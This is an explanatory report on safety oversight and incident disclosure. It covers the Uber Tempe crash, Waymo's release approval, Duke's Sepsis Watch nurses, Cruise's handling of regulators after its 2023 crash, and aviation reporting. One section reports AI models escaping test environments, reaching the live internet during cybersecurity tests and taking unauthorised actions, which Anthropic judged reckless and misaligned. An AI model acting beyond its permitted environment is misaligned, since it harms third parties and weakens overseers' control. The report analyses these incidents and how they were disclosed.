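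Some employees do have influence without formal power. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who push executives towards stronger safety measures and criticise them in public. Companies have offered some of the most sought-after researchers hundreds of millions of dollars, and don't want to lose them. The article usefully balances the interview studies, but the influence it describes depends on a researcher's market value. A contractor who finds the same danger has no such protection, and the researchers could lose theirs once AI does more of their work.

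### Running a lab like a nuclear plant

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned in October 2026. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) summarises his essay for *The Atlantic*, in which he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer works as AI grows more capable. He praised his colleagues but thought that a company rushing from launch to launch couldn't take enough care. He argued that AI companies should learn from nuclear plants, which use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

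Authority also works differently at nuclear plants. American regulations require that the people who check quality at a plant have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". An outside regulator licenses the plant and can order it to close, and control-room operators can shut the reactor down themselves. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had none of these powers. If an AI company copied the layers of backup without the independence, its managers could still overrule the additional reviews.

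The comparison with nuclear power is weaker on the engineering. Engineers understand the physics of a reactor well, and a new plant usually resembles earlier ones. OpenAI wants to make safety cases like the nuclear industry's but doubts that they can be as rigorous, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed. That difficulty also supports Robinson, since people who can't predict a system's failures have more reason to go slowly. In reply to his essay, OpenAI said it was tightening the security of its research and testing, improving its monitoring and working more with outside testers. In November it started placing assessors from four outside organisations inside the company, on terms set out in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

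### The case for letting managers decide

Delay can also hurt people. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels, so a rule that kept those plants from opening would have led to more deaths, even if it had been carefully designed to prevent accidents. During a large power cut, a customer of the electricity supplier whose oxygen machine has stopped may be in the phone queue behind fifty people who only want to know when the lights will come back on. Extending the chatbot might get that customer to a person sooner, a benefit that a safety reviewer will miss if they consider only what the chatbot could say wrong.

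Managers also have to consider what competitors will do. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, just after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. If only the more careful company stops, the public still gets a powerful model, made by the less careful one. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power.

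Under OpenAI's framework, the company may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI confirms the facts, announces the change, judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but management would be judging whether they had been met when it most wanted to launch.

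Another objection is that giving more reviewers a veto stops more changes, including safe ones. Suppose the supplier considers 100 changes to its chatbot, 5 of them dangerous. Each reviewer recognises a dangerous change 60 per cent of the time and wrongly objects to a safe one 10 per cent of the time. If the reviewers judge independently and any one of them can stop a change, the results are as follows.

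| Reviewers with a veto | Dangerous changes that go ahead | Safe changes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 5 | about 10 of 95 |
| 3 | 0.3 of 5 | about 26 of 95 |
| 5 | 0.05 of 5 | about 39 of 95 |

Increasing the number of vetoes from three to five blocks about fifty more safe changes for each additional dangerous one it prevents. That would be absurd if the worst result were a wrong answer about tariffs. It could be worth it if a customer might die, and easily worth it for a model that can attack well-defended computer systems. The calculation treats a stop as permanent. If the stop lasts two weeks and ends with a decision, blocking a safe change does much less harm.

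Reviewers make mistakes, but they also have motives of their own. A reviewer with a veto is safer saying no, because people remember who approved a launch that went wrong but seldom who blocked one that would have gone well. A department might also withhold approval to get a bigger budget or settle an old quarrel. These motives are reasons to require written grounds for a refusal and a date for reconsidering them. They are weaker reasons to give the final decision to a manager whose bonus depends on the launch, because the bonus gives that manager a motive to approve it.

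Formal power can also fail when its holders don't explain their decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used their strongest power and dismissed Altman, as they were legally entitled to do. They told the public only that he had not been consistently candid with them, and gave staff almost nothing to judge the decision by. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

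## What reaches the operators once the system is in use

Few systems meet every safety requirement on their own at launch. Where one falls short, somebody often adds a sentence such as "the operator will intervene" to the procedures, and a nurse, a safety driver or a call handler then has to meet the requirement that the engineers couldn't. For example, if the electricity supplier's engineers can't get the chatbot to recognise customers who write only that "the machine has stopped", the launch plan can say that a call handler will watch the conversations and take over.

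That sentence rests on assumptions about the handler, and nobody may have tested them.

| Assumption | What to find out before launch |
|---|---|
| Attention | Will the operator be watching when the system fails, after weeks in which it hasn't? |
| Time | How long is there between the first sign of trouble and the harm? |
| Information | Can the operator tell that the system is wrong? |
| Authority | May the operator act alone, and will other people go along with it? |

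All four of these have to hold at once. If each held independently nine times out of ten, all four would hold only about two times out of three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber's self-driving division was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was fitted with the division's own sensors and software, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

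| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classes her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | "Other" again, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
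| 1.2 | "Bicycle" again, fully in the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds, and the software starts to slow the car gently |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors had detected the woman early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a newly detected object even though she was walking steadily across the road.

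Uber had built in the one-second delay for emergencies that needed hard braking. It worried that a false alarm could make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but she got no alert that the delay had begun. If the braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

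The delay mattered because, when it began, the car was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres a second, and was an estimated 22 metres from the point of impact.

Stopping distance at the software's braking limit (7 m/s²) = 19.3² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

Stopping distance at the car's full braking power (9 m/s²) = 19.3² ÷ (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres

Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at much less than 39 mph.

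The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking system on. The car avoided the woman in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham, a British research centre, re-enacted the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

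There was a sensible aim behind each of the choices that left the operator as the main safeguard.

| Choice | Aim | What it left to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Delay hard braking by a second | Engineers wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms | Recognising the emergency before the software acted |
| Switch off Volvo's emergency braking | Engineers at both companies expected radar interference and conflicting commands to the brakes | Being the only backup |
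| Use one operator per car instead of two, from autumn 2017 | Managers wanted more test cars on the road, and a new tablet had made it easier to record events | Watching the road and recording events alone |

Nobody had the job of considering these choices together. The division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, without any experience in safety management.

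The assumption that the operator would watch the road failed first. She was streaming a television show on her phone, which Uber's rules prohibited. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. But Uber had reason to expect inattention. She had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at noticing failures as automation becomes more reliable. A camera recorded her throughout, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule.

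The operator could take control at any time by touching the brake or the wheel, but the alert gave her only a fifth of a second to react. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds, which the NTSB considered probably enough. Her tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, but it didn't show that the software had spent four seconds switching between classifications.

Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Its trainers used motorised dummies to teach operators to watch for such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they routinely met them during tests. The company had recognised the safety requirement but relied only on the operators to meet it.

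The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They later charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Elish's "moral crumple zone" only partly describes her position, because she could probably have prevented the death by doing her job. But other people had already removed the safeguards that would have mattered when she failed to do it.

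Most of these choices were reversible. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had brought back the second operator, removed the delay and changed the software to expect pedestrians anywhere. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on, after changing the frequency of its own radars to solve the interference problem. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, although it was by then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, where a false alarm is less dangerous.

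### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo's taxis have no human driver to take over, so the company has to settle more before a launch. No federal agency does this for it. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) explains that guidance from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, is not binding. The agency acts mainly after deployment, through investigations, compulsory crash reports and recalls.

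In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe how Waymo, their employer, approves new releases. The company judges each release by twelve criteria, including predicted collisions compared with those of human drivers, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, obeying the rules of the road, and cybersecurity. Every testing method has an owner who reports on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders turns these reports into a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. Engineering, product, operations, safety and legal staff all take part.

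The board approves the targets before the evaluation starts. It can attach conditions, such as a limit on the fleet's total mileage, a gradual rollout, or fewer miles in a city with less predictable weather. After the launch, staff monitor the cars and can suspend the service. Uber's test programme had no comparable division of responsibility in 2018.

Outsiders can't see how strict the process is, because Favarò and colleagues don't publish the targets. They argue that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. None of the twelve criteria takes priority over the others, so the board has to use judgement to combine them. Other companies have the same difficulty. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reported no generally effective way to decide when a driverless system is safe enough.

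School buses have been a hard test of this process. For the criterion on road rules, Waymo's staff have to interpret each rule, turn it into requirements that engineers can test, and set minimum scores. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. Some Waymo cars slowed or stopped as they should, then drove on. State officials counted at least 19 illegal passes between the start of the school year and December 2025, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

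Waymo updated the software that November and announced a recall in December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did, and it declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. The authorities were judging the cars by the law rather than by how they compared with human drivers.

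In January 2026 a driverless car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus. After other drivers had gone past, the car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB. Nobody was hurt. The assistant had the authority to release the car but was wrong about the facts, and the car would have obeyed the law if it had stayed where it was. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use remote assistants.

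In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished updating the cars, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026). Three weeks later Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for two other faults (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

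None of this shows that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Kusano and colleagues (2025), also at Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with a human benchmark and found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Favarò and colleagues argue that approval should depend on both overall figures like this one and behaviour in particular situations, and the school bus cases show why. But without a published target for school buses, outsiders can't tell whether the releases fell short of Waymo's standard or met a standard that was too low.

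### The nurses who made Sepsis Watch work

The invented infection alert has a real counterpart, Sepsis Watch, at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina. The system uses patients' records to estimate their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital introduced it in the emergency department in November 2018. Sendak and colleagues (2020), who developed and evaluated it, describe the work in *"The Human Body Is a Black Box"*.

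A rapid response nurse monitored a list of patients on a tablet. When the software rated someone as high-risk, the nurse phoned the doctor in the emergency department, who decided what to do. The team didn't send the alerts to everyone treating a patient because it wanted to keep staff from ignoring them.

In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Elish and Watkins studied what these phone calls required of the nurses. The planned procedure was to watch the list and call the doctor. It didn't take into account that the nurse worked in another part of the hospital, hadn't examined the patient, and had to advise a more senior colleague, possibly a stranger, about a patient already in that colleague's care. The software also gave a risk score without explaining it, so the nurse couldn't tell the doctor the reason for the score.

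The nurses worked out for themselves how to make these calls. They read the patient's chart first so they could answer the doctor's questions. They learned when to call and how to word the message so that a busy doctor would hear it as help rather than an order. Elish and Watkins call this repair work because the tool had disrupted the usual relations between nurses and doctors, and the nurses had to mend them. Anyone who looked only at the software would miss most of this skilled work.

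Sepsis Watch did better than Uber's test car on most of the assumptions. Watching the list was an assigned job, and the nurse usually had minutes to act instead of seconds. The nurses filled the gap in information by reading charts. They lacked authority, since only the doctor could order treatment, and they made up for this with tact.

Unplanned work like this is easy to cut by mistake. Uber's second operator also watched the road and, by being there, reminded the driver to pay attention, but Uber listed the job as recording events. When a tablet made recording easier, the second operator seemed unnecessary. A hospital manager could likewise conclude that the nurse only passes on a score that the software could text to the doctor. Replacing the nurse's call with a text would save the nurse's time, but nobody would read the chart first, and the doctor might soon ignore the texts.

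The two accounts of Sepsis Watch aren't independent, because Elish also co-wrote the paper by Sendak and colleagues. Duke had an in-house team that could talk to the nurses and change the tool, whereas many hospitals buy finished software. Both accounts are better evidence of how staff made the alerts usable than of whether the alerts saved lives.

### What gets lost between clinicians and engineers

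The nurses at Duke could read the chart to recover what the score left out. Sometimes the operators' knowledge disappears earlier, when engineers turn clinical records into training data. For *Bridging Knowledge Gaps in Clinical AI*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2024) interviewed six clinical and seven technical experts from two American research projects on speech therapy by video. One project was developing a tool to assess bilingual children's language at home. The other was looking for ways to help adults with brain injuries learn to use voice assistants such as Alexa.

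Both groups worked on the same recordings but for different purposes. The clinicians labelled what happened in a session according to professional guidelines. In the children's project, two of them went through every definition in their codebook together to make sure they applied it the same way in Mandarin and English. Another found it hardest to decide when to start and stop recording the conversation between parent and child around a session, because only some of it mattered.

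The technical experts cleaned the data, removed noise and tried out transcription tools. One of them described the goal as reducing the time clinicians spent listening and labelling. Saving time is a real benefit, but this description presents labelling mainly as a burden. Clinicians also use their judgement when they label, and a spreadsheet may not capture it. A clinician who worked with the adults said that "the subjective part" was hard to understand for anyone who hadn't been in the session.

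Clinicians and engineers may interpret the same recording differently, which could affect a safety requirement. Suppose a patient with a brain injury pauses for a long time before each command. A clinician may see the pause as a symptom, while an engineer preparing the audio for transcription may delete it as silence to make the file cleaner. A tool trained on the cleaned files might then stop listening before the patient has finished, and the therapist would have to find a workaround after launch.

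Yao and colleagues found that concrete examples from the data helped as boundary objects, because both sides could point to the same clip or row while they discussed it. People with experience in both fields also helped by explaining each side's terms to the other. The study covers two early-stage academic projects, and the researchers recruited whoever was available, so it can't show how well these methods would work with a commercial product that thousands of clinicians use.

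### Hospital AI committees

Many hospitals now have a committee that reviews AI tools, which could give nurses and therapists a regular way to influence how those tools are used. Surveys show that hospitals are evaluating the tools but reveal little about who takes part. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports that 65 per cent of hospitals in a 2023 national survey used predictive models. Of these, 61 per cent had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44 per cent had tested for bias. Hospitals that had more money or built their own models were more likely to run such tests.

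A test on local patients would reveal that only 16 per cent of the invented hospital's alerts were right. By 2024 the share of hospitals using predictive models had risen to 71 per cent, according to a federal report, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025). Most of these hospitals said that several groups shared responsibility for evaluating the models. Sharing responsibility can bring in more kinds of knowledge, but it can also lead each group to assume that another has checked, as may have happened with Meta's chatbot standards.

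In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. It advises hospitals to set up formal oversight, monitor tools after launch, and report safety problems confidentially to an outside body. Neither survey shows whether a nurse sits on the committee, or whether the committee would withdraw a tool because nurses objected. A committee that meets once a month and sees only accuracy figures would probably have learned nothing about the phone calls at Duke.

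### What operators can send back

Uber gave its operators a way to report problems. While the car was moving, they could tag an outside event, an unusual action by the software or a fault in the equipment with one or two touches of the tablet. If they took over from the software, two icons appeared for ten seconds: "Critical" for a potentially dangerous situation and "Autonomy" for other odd behaviour. They could report the details to a supervisor afterwards.

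Tagging events on a tablet suited engineers who had to sort thousands of them, and it kept the operator's eyes on the road. But each tag described a single moment. An operator could tag one person crossing outside a crosswalk, and another the next night. Somebody still had to put the tags together and conclude that the software needed to expect people to cross anywhere. The operators knew this from experience, but the tablet gave them no way to propose a requirement.

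Reports of this kind can easily be classified as user error, because an engineer who receives one will normally check whether the system met its specification. On the night of the Tempe crash, Uber's software recorded no sensor or system failure. It delayed braking and then slowed gently, as its designers had intended. The clearest breach of a written rule was the operator's use of her phone. A rule requiring the operator to intervene also invites the kind of blame that Kroll and colleagues describe, even if no one could have followed it.

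Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* had trouble reproducing failures, and when nobody can reproduce a failure, it is tempting to blame the user. Operators may also leave out details because they don't know the engineers need them. Handley and colleagues (2024) examined 429 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about medical devices that use AI, and in about a third of the reports they couldn't tell whether the AI had contributed to the problem.

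There are no good figures on how often people misclassify design problems as user error. Lyell and colleagues (2023) studied 266 safety events involving medical devices that use machine learning, and attributed 93 per cent to the device and 7 per cent to the way people used it. This suggests that user error is far from the usual explanation, at least when outside researchers classify the events. But the problems with use were about four times as likely to harm someone, so misclassifying one could hide a serious design fault.

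Suppose a call handler at the electricity supplier reports that the chatbot failed to pass on a customer whose oxygen machine had stopped. The report form offers "technical fault", "customer error" and "handler error". The chatbot still catches more than 95 per cent of the test messages, so an engineer rules out a technical fault. Nobody wants to blame the customer. Under the launch plan, a handler is supposed to watch the conversations, so the supervisor ticks "handler error" and books the handler on a refresher course. If the form also had a box for "instruction could not be followed", the handler could write that 60 conversations were open at the time and that this one was marked "billing".

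## What is disclosed after an accident

Suppose the customer whose oxygen machine had stopped ends up in hospital. The engineers, the company's lawyer and the handler each have a good reason to want a different record. The engineers will want the handler's note that 60 conversations were open and everything the customer typed, because they can't prevent a repeat without them. The lawyer will notice that the same note could help the customer's family prove that the supplier understaffed the queue. The handler may fear that the note looks like an admission of fault.

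### Legal privilege

In American law, attorney–client privilege lets clients refuse to disclose confidential communications they had with a lawyer to get legal advice. The privilege exists so that clients will tell their lawyers the truth, even when it is embarrassing. A related rule protects most documents that people prepare because they expect a lawsuit.

In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court confirmed that a company's attorney-client privilege can cover what ordinary employees tell its lawyers, but not the underlying facts. If the handler tells the supplier's lawyer about the 60 conversations, the family's lawyer normally can't demand the memo of that discussion, but can still ask the handler how many conversations were open.

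That works only if somebody remembers the fact or recorded it elsewhere, and the prospect of a lawsuit affects what people write long before an accident. An engineer who writes "this could kill someone" in a ticket creates evidence that the company foresaw the danger, so a cautious lawyer may advise staff not to speculate in writing and to raise worries by phone. The advice has some merit, since a careless exaggeration can mislead a jury, but a colleague who searches the tickets a year later won't find the warning. If the engineer sends the warning only to a lawyer, other engineers may not see it either, because sharing a privileged message too widely can end the privilege.

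Staff at Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), labeled many of their messages "ACP", presumably for attorney–client privilege. On the night of the company's worst accident, an employee began a message with "ACP" and then asked an engineer whether a pedestrian was under the car while it kept moving. This was an engineering question, and the label alone did not make it privileged.

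### The Cruise crash

The message is public because Cruise and GM hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators after the accident. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise filed the report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), along with a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had also hired (Cruise, 2024).

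At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. About three seconds later, the Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped. Almost immediately, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with serious injuries.

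Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have either. But an alert human driver, it wrote, would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without looking. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, off to one side, so the software recorded a side collision. It was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over in the outermost lane after a side collision. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map kept the software from detecting this, so the car drove on and dragged her.

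Exponent found no faulty sensor and no sign that the software had failed to run as written. The design was wrong for the situation, as in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe. Cruise later wrote an update that would have kept the car still.

#### Who knew, and when

A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. But the information took hours to reach the people who would brief regulators, and some never got it.

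| Time on 3 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:16 a.m. | Press staff draft a statement that the car stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian, not yet knowing that this is wrong |
| 2:14 a.m. | A full 45-second video becomes available, but nobody receives an alert |
| 3:45 a.m. | Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, tells an online channel of 77 staff that the car appears to have moved with the pedestrian underneath |
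| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people join a crisis meeting, which discusses the dragging |
| 6:28 a.m. | Staff receive a link to the full video |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and decide not to change the company's public statement |
| 10:30 a.m. | Staff brief NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator |
| 11:30 a.m. | Staff brief California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) |
| 12:40 p.m. | Engineers present their analysis and raise the question of grounding the fleet; the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decide against it |

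Cruise's leaders were focused on the news coverage. Early reports had blamed the company for the whole accident without mentioning the Nissan, and Cruise was right to correct them. But its press staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had come to "a complete stop", when senior members of the team already knew this was misleading. The press staff dropped the phrase only on 13 October, after a lawyer objected.

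#### Letting the video speak for itself

Cruise's staff planned to play regulators the full video and then answer questions. They called this letting the video "speak for itself". According to notes, a deputy general counsel described the car's second movement as the "biggest issue candidly" before the NHTSA briefing. The team drafted an answer in case someone asked about it, but did not plan to raise it.

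Wood played the video from his home computer, and the connection kept failing. He paused it at the moment of impact to take questions and never resumed. The NHTSA staff didn't ask about the dragging, which they hadn't seen, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. The same deputy general counsel joined the DMV briefing an hour later, where nobody raised it either. The chief legal officer, who also attended, told investigators that he hadn't yet heard about the dragging.

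| Agency | What it learned on 3 October | What came later |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Saw the video over a poor connection; Cruise didn't mention the dragging | It asked for nothing more |
| NHTSA | Saw part of the video, then received a full copy in the afternoon | Two written reports omitted the dragging; a third, on 3 November, included it |
| California DMV | Disputed: most Cruise staff recalled playing the full video, while the DMV said the footage ended at the first stop | Received the full video on 13 October |
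| CPUC | Heard a summary by phone without the dragging; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered the video | Received the video on 19 October, with a written account of the pullover that omitted the dragging |
| City transport, police and fire departments | Saw the full video clearly and asked about the movement, which Cruise confirmed | |

The city officials had the video replayed as many as six times. Two of the four Cruise employees in that meeting were also seeing it for the first time, and one compared noticing the car move again to a "jolt of lightning". This is good evidence that Cruise wasn't hiding the video from everyone. It also shows that the regulators would have been unlikely to miss the movement if the connection had worked or if anyone who knew about it had told them.

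NHTSA's written report form requires "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise had assigned the reports to a paralegal, who said he didn't know about the dragging. The deputy general counsel who had called the dragging the biggest issue was one of the people who had to approve his first report, but nobody discussed including it. For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates, "in particular" on the pedestrian's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning he had no medical news. The paralegal took this to mean no updates of any kind and filed the same account again, without a lawyer's review.

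#### Findings and penalties

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Its investigators wrote that "there was no captain of the ship". Different people attended each briefing, and no senior leader brought them together afterwards to compare what regulators had asked. The investigators thought lawyers and government affairs staff should have taken charge of disclosure instead of leaving an engineer to play a video. They recommended that a regulatory lawyer and either a senior engineer or safety chief approve every accident report.

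The investigators found no evidence that employees had set out to mislead regulators, although they heard second-hand that someone had said "we dodged a bullet" after the DMV briefing. That conclusion needs some caution because Cruise and GM were the firm's clients, and a finding of confusion would damage them less than a finding of deceit. The investigators also interviewed no regulators, and a forensic search couldn't establish which video the DMV saw. In SFMTA's *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2024), the city rejected both commissioned reports as inaccurate and incomplete, and objected to the use of its own meeting as proof of Cruise's good faith.

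In November 2024 Cruise accepted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if Cruise met their conditions. Companies have reasons to settle besides guilt, so the admission doesn't establish what any particular employee intended. But it is hard to reconcile with the explanation that bad internet connections were the only problem. Cruise had also shown prosecutors some privileged documents under a limited waiver.

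| Recipient | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC | $112,500 | Withholding information for 15 days, at $7,500 a day |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Omitting the dragging from two reports |
| Federal government, in the criminal case | $500,000 | The false record |
| The pedestrian | $8 million | Settlement |

Claims Journal (2024) reported that the CPUC's fine was the maximum the agency could impose. NHTSA's *Consent Order* also led Cruise to amend four older crash reports. In its report on the settlement, SFist (2024) noted that the state had rejected calls for an independent investigation. All three fines, about $2.1 million in total, were for what Cruise had told regulators rather than for how its car had driven.

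Losing its permit hurt Cruise far more, and the two failures are harder to separate in that case. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gave two grounds: the cars weren't safe for the public, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV had learned of the second movement from another agency. It might have suspended the permit for the dragging alone, but if Cruise had explained the fault on the first day, it could at least have asked for time to fix it.

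Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles. GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's managers and laid off nearly a quarter of Cruise's almost 4,000 staff, according to Fortune (2024). In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business. It cited cost and competition, so the accident may only have hastened the decision.

The software engineer Dan Luu argues that the conduct Quinn Emanuel condemned is normal at technology companies, and probably more open than the conduct of most large ones. He sees a clash between their culture and the culture of industries where mistakes kill people. AI developers come from the same technology culture.

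### Anthropic's break-ins and the FTC

Anthropic faced a similar decision in July 2026, when it found the first three of Claude's break-ins during security tests. Nobody had been hurt, but the incidents were embarrassing for a company that markets itself on safety. Anthropic described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic also urged other developers to search their records and promised to update its account if the details changed.

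The test instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In September, along with the fourth incident, Anthropic published a harsher judgement of the models. It said they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, and it called this misaligned, though it found no attempt at concealment. *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, noze's commentary on the report, points out that this contradicts the company's explanation in July. *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) calls the September judgement one of the year's more uncomfortable self-assessments by a major lab.

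Anthropic published a correction that made it look worse, the opposite of what Cruise did with its "complete stop" statement. Anthropic also arranged a more independent investigation than Cruise's. Cruise's investigator, Quinn Emanuel, had unlimited access to the company's staff and documents, but it was the company's own law firm. Anthropic gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to employees, and it allowed those employees to share confidential information. The first agreement with METR ran for eight weeks.

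Anthropic still chose what to look for and what to publish. The comparison with Cruise is also biased, because outsiders can judge only the incidents that a developer discloses or someone else discovers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses a separate case in which Claude took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had reported the case first.

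Developers now have more to lose by being frank. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said it had sent such demands to people at other AI companies, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

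The FTC is using its power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it can compare what a company told the public with what its staff wrote to one another. This gives a company a reason to publish bad news before an investigator finds it, but it also gives staff a reason to write less. The companies can normally withhold privileged documents, so they also have a reason to route incident reviews through lawyers. The FTC has announced no findings, and nothing public shows whether staff at either company have changed their habits.

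### Protected reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood what their clearance and chart allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

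The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a national reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began to collect the reports instead. Its staff remove identifying details, then share the lessons across the industry. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence for it. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the past five years.

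To see why the promise matters, suppose three crews encounter the same fault before it kills anyone, and each decides independently whether to report it.

Each reports with probability 20%: chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

Each reports with probability 70%: chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97%

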